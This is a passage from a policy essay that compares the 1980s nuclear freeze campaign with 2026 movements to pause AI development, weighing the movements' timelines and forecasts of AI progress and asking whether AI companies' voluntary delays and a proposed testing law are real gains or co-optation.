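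AI also causes harm differently. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy in some respects, and quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful, improvable tool to the public. Much of the harm would come later, from users. Gibbons accepts that the analogy draws attention to the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Gibbons also wants the government to have more time to deal with advanced AI, so it is possible to reject parts of the analogy and still support a slowdown.

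AI pause campaigners may benefit from the fact that people who use AI at work or school are constantly reminded of it. Most Americans supported the nuclear freeze but rarely thought about nuclear war. It is hard to predict whether regular use will make people more worried about AI or more attached to it.

### Warnings from inside the companies

A former CIA director and retired admirals supported the nuclear freeze, but the officials in charge of American weapons campaigned against it. In 2026, people still running AI companies are asking for a slowdown. Irreplaceable's page quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who warned on September 14 that people "could lose control of the future to AI." Reagan could accuse foreign agents of stirring up the freeze movement, but it would be difficult to dismiss Altman's warning that way.

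These warnings make the danger more credible and help campaigners recruit, but they also give the companies a large say over the remedy. The digital rights group Fight for the Future titled a 2026 statement *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. That advice is sensible, because an executive can be right about a danger and still propose a solution that suits the company.

### Harms that people already feel

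The best reason to think an AI movement could avoid the freeze's fate is that some of its grievances are current. The freeze campaign warned about a war that had not happened. Irreplaceable accuses AI companies of "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate" and surveilling communities. *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026) describes people already organizing against data centers and automated license-plate cameras. Anger about an electricity bill or a lost job does not depend on a frightening speech by the president, so it may last after news coverage moves on.

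But many of these harms have remedies that would not slow the most advanced AI. A city can ban license-plate cameras while a lab trains its next model, and a company could calm a town by paying for its electricity. People who want AI under public control may also object to the priorities of people who mainly fear extinction. *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) shows that even members of one political organization who agree that the industry is bad disagree about why. The freeze campaign dealt with such differences by keeping a single demand, which held the coalition together until Congress had voted on it.

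### Thirty-seven months

Forsberg and her allies published the "Call" in April 1980, and the House passed the freeze resolution in May 1983, 37 months later. The table applies the movement's pace to two possible starting dates for the AI campaigns, the open letter of March 2023 and Irreplaceable's launch in August 2026.

| Freeze milestone | Months after the "Call" | Counting from March 2023 | Counting from August 2026 |
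|---|---|---|---|
| First local vote, November 1980 | 7 | October 2023 | March 2027 |
| Senate resolution introduced, March 1982 | 23 | February 2025 | July 2028 |
| Central Park rally, June 1982 | 26 | May 2025 | October 2028 |
| House vote, May 1983 | 37 | April 2026 | September 2029 |
| INF treaty, December 1987 | 92 | November 2030 | April 2034 |
| U.S. testing law, October 1992 | 150 | September 2035 | February 2039 |

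The AI campaign is already behind the freeze movement's pace if it began with the 2023 letter, because neither chamber of Congress has voted for a pause. It has time to match that pace if it began with Irreplaceable, whose published schedule runs to January 1, 2030, about 40 months after the group's launch. The schedule calls for binding rules by then, a more ambitious goal than the House's freeze resolution, which was nonbinding.

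Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect the technology to move faster. In November 2026 they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

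The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. From this the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their various methods then gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

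On the freeze's schedule, a campaign that started in August 2026 would win its House vote in September 2029. Even the forecasting method that gives the latest date predicts a superhuman AI researcher more than a year before that vote. The forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their dates leave little time to build support through four years of town meetings, as the freeze campaign did.

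Forecasts like these can change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the group shortened them sharply, after evidence to which even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. A slowdown could also surprise the group, so a campaign aimed at 2029 may still be in time.

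The freeze movement also came too late to stop NATO's missiles, which began arriving in Europe 43 months after the "Call." The INF treaty later removed them, so the effort still wasn't worthless. An AI campaign can count on a second chance only if governments can still withdraw a dangerous system after someone has built it.

The freeze movement influenced officials much sooner than it won a vote. Reagan announced his START proposal 25 months after the "Call," partly in response to the movement. AI companies have reacted even faster. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on September 12, 2026, four days after that month's first prominent resignation. The timing is a strong argument against repeating the freeze's sequence of local votes, national endorsements and congressional action, but a weaker one against public pressure, which can affect executives and presidents long before it produces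 a law.

### Are the companies' offers co-optation?

Reagan's rival proposals suggest four questions to ask about an offer to a protest movement: whether it binds anyone, whether outsiders can check it, whether it stops what the campaign wants stopped, and whether mobilization falls afterward.

Anthropic made the most specific new offer on November 30. It postponed the start of its next Claude model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Ortutay reports that Amodei also proposed a law requiring tests by government agencies or licensed outside organizations. The law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security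 had improved to match.

| Offer | Whom it binds | Who could check it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, September | OpenAI, by its own choice | People with access to OpenAI | Training of its top models, until it has more safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Anthropic, by its own choice | People with access to Anthropic | The start of its next model, for at least six weeks |
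| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Anthropic, by its own choice | People with access to Anthropic | Use of a new model to improve later ones, for 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | AI companies, if Congress passes it | Government or licensed testers | Models above a threshold without matching safeguards |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Nobody, until the labs agree | Undecided | Models above each limit, until safeguards are ready |

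The voluntary steps do poorly on the first three questions. A company can cancel its own promise, and none of these steps amounts to the freeze that campaigners want. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve, so the delay holds back more progress than its length suggests. The delay is still small compared with the gap between forecasts, which is more than a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had echoed Anthropic's call without offering details.

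The proposed law is a harder case. It would bind companies that disliked it, and outsiders could check their compliance. PauseAI wants developers to stop until they prove that advanced AI is safe, while Amodei wants to block models above a threshold until their safeguards are good enough. The two policies could have nearly the same effect if the threshold were low and the test demanding, but with a high threshold or an easy test, companies could continue almost as before. In the same essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

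Mobilization has not yet fallen. The walkout and the lawsuit both came after the companies began talking about a slowdown in September, although Irreplaceable had started planning the walkout by then. But the freeze movement's Central Park rally and the state referendums also came after Reagan said "I'm with you" in April 1982 and announced his START proposal in May. News coverage of the freeze did not fall until after 1983, at least 19 months after the START proposal. Nineteen months from Amodei's first essay is April 2028, so the absence of a decline by December 2026 is very weak evidence either way.

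A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects skilled political actors to take control of whatever political will the "stop AI" movement creates. The commenter's example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from railroads but may have helped them suppress competition. An AI testing law could also suppress competition if the largest companies were the only ones that could afford to comply. It could also work like the build-down, which gave members of Congress an arms control measure to support while they voted for the MX missile.

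There is still a good case for treating the offers as real gains. Meyer tells activists that victories take a long time and are never enough, and the history of the freeze supports him. Reagan's zero option became a treaty because the administration could not easily withdraw it once Gorbachev accepted. Amodei has now said publicly that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and a senator can quote him when Anthropic objects to a particular threshold.

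The offers could also help build the tests, agreed measures of capability and teams of inspectors who understand the companies that any pause treaty would require. These would still be useful if the first law turned out to be weak. The 14-day wait is short, but it applies to the most worrying step, using one model to build the next, and campaigners can ask for it to be extended to 14 weeks.

So these offers can be both co-optation and progress, as the opening of START was. The proposed law deserves to be taken more seriously than the voluntary delays. The best test will be whether Anthropic still supports it when Congress adds a threshold that would stop a model the company wants to train.

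### How much one case can prove

One case is enough to disprove a sweeping claim. The freeze shows that a movement can influence a hostile president without winning its main demand, and that a large majority in the polls does not guarantee a policy. The zero option also shows how officials might again make offers largely for show.

The freeze alone cannot establish a success rate for such campaigns. Someone who starts by considering every possible rate equally likely, then counts the freeze as a clear success, should be 95 percent sure only that the rate is between 16 and 99 percent. Counting the freeze as a failure gives a range of about 1 to 84 percent. Both calculations assume that AI campaigns are the same kind of thing as the freeze, which is what the two sides dispute.

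People also choose historical examples after they know how they turned out. Irreplaceable goes straight from the 1982 rally to the end of the crisis, and Krauthammer went from Reagan's military buildup to the fall of the Berlin Wall. Each account leaves out years when the cause it credits seemed to be failing. A better test would define success in advance and compare many campaigns opposing profitable or strategically important technologies, including those that failed early and are now mostly forgotten.
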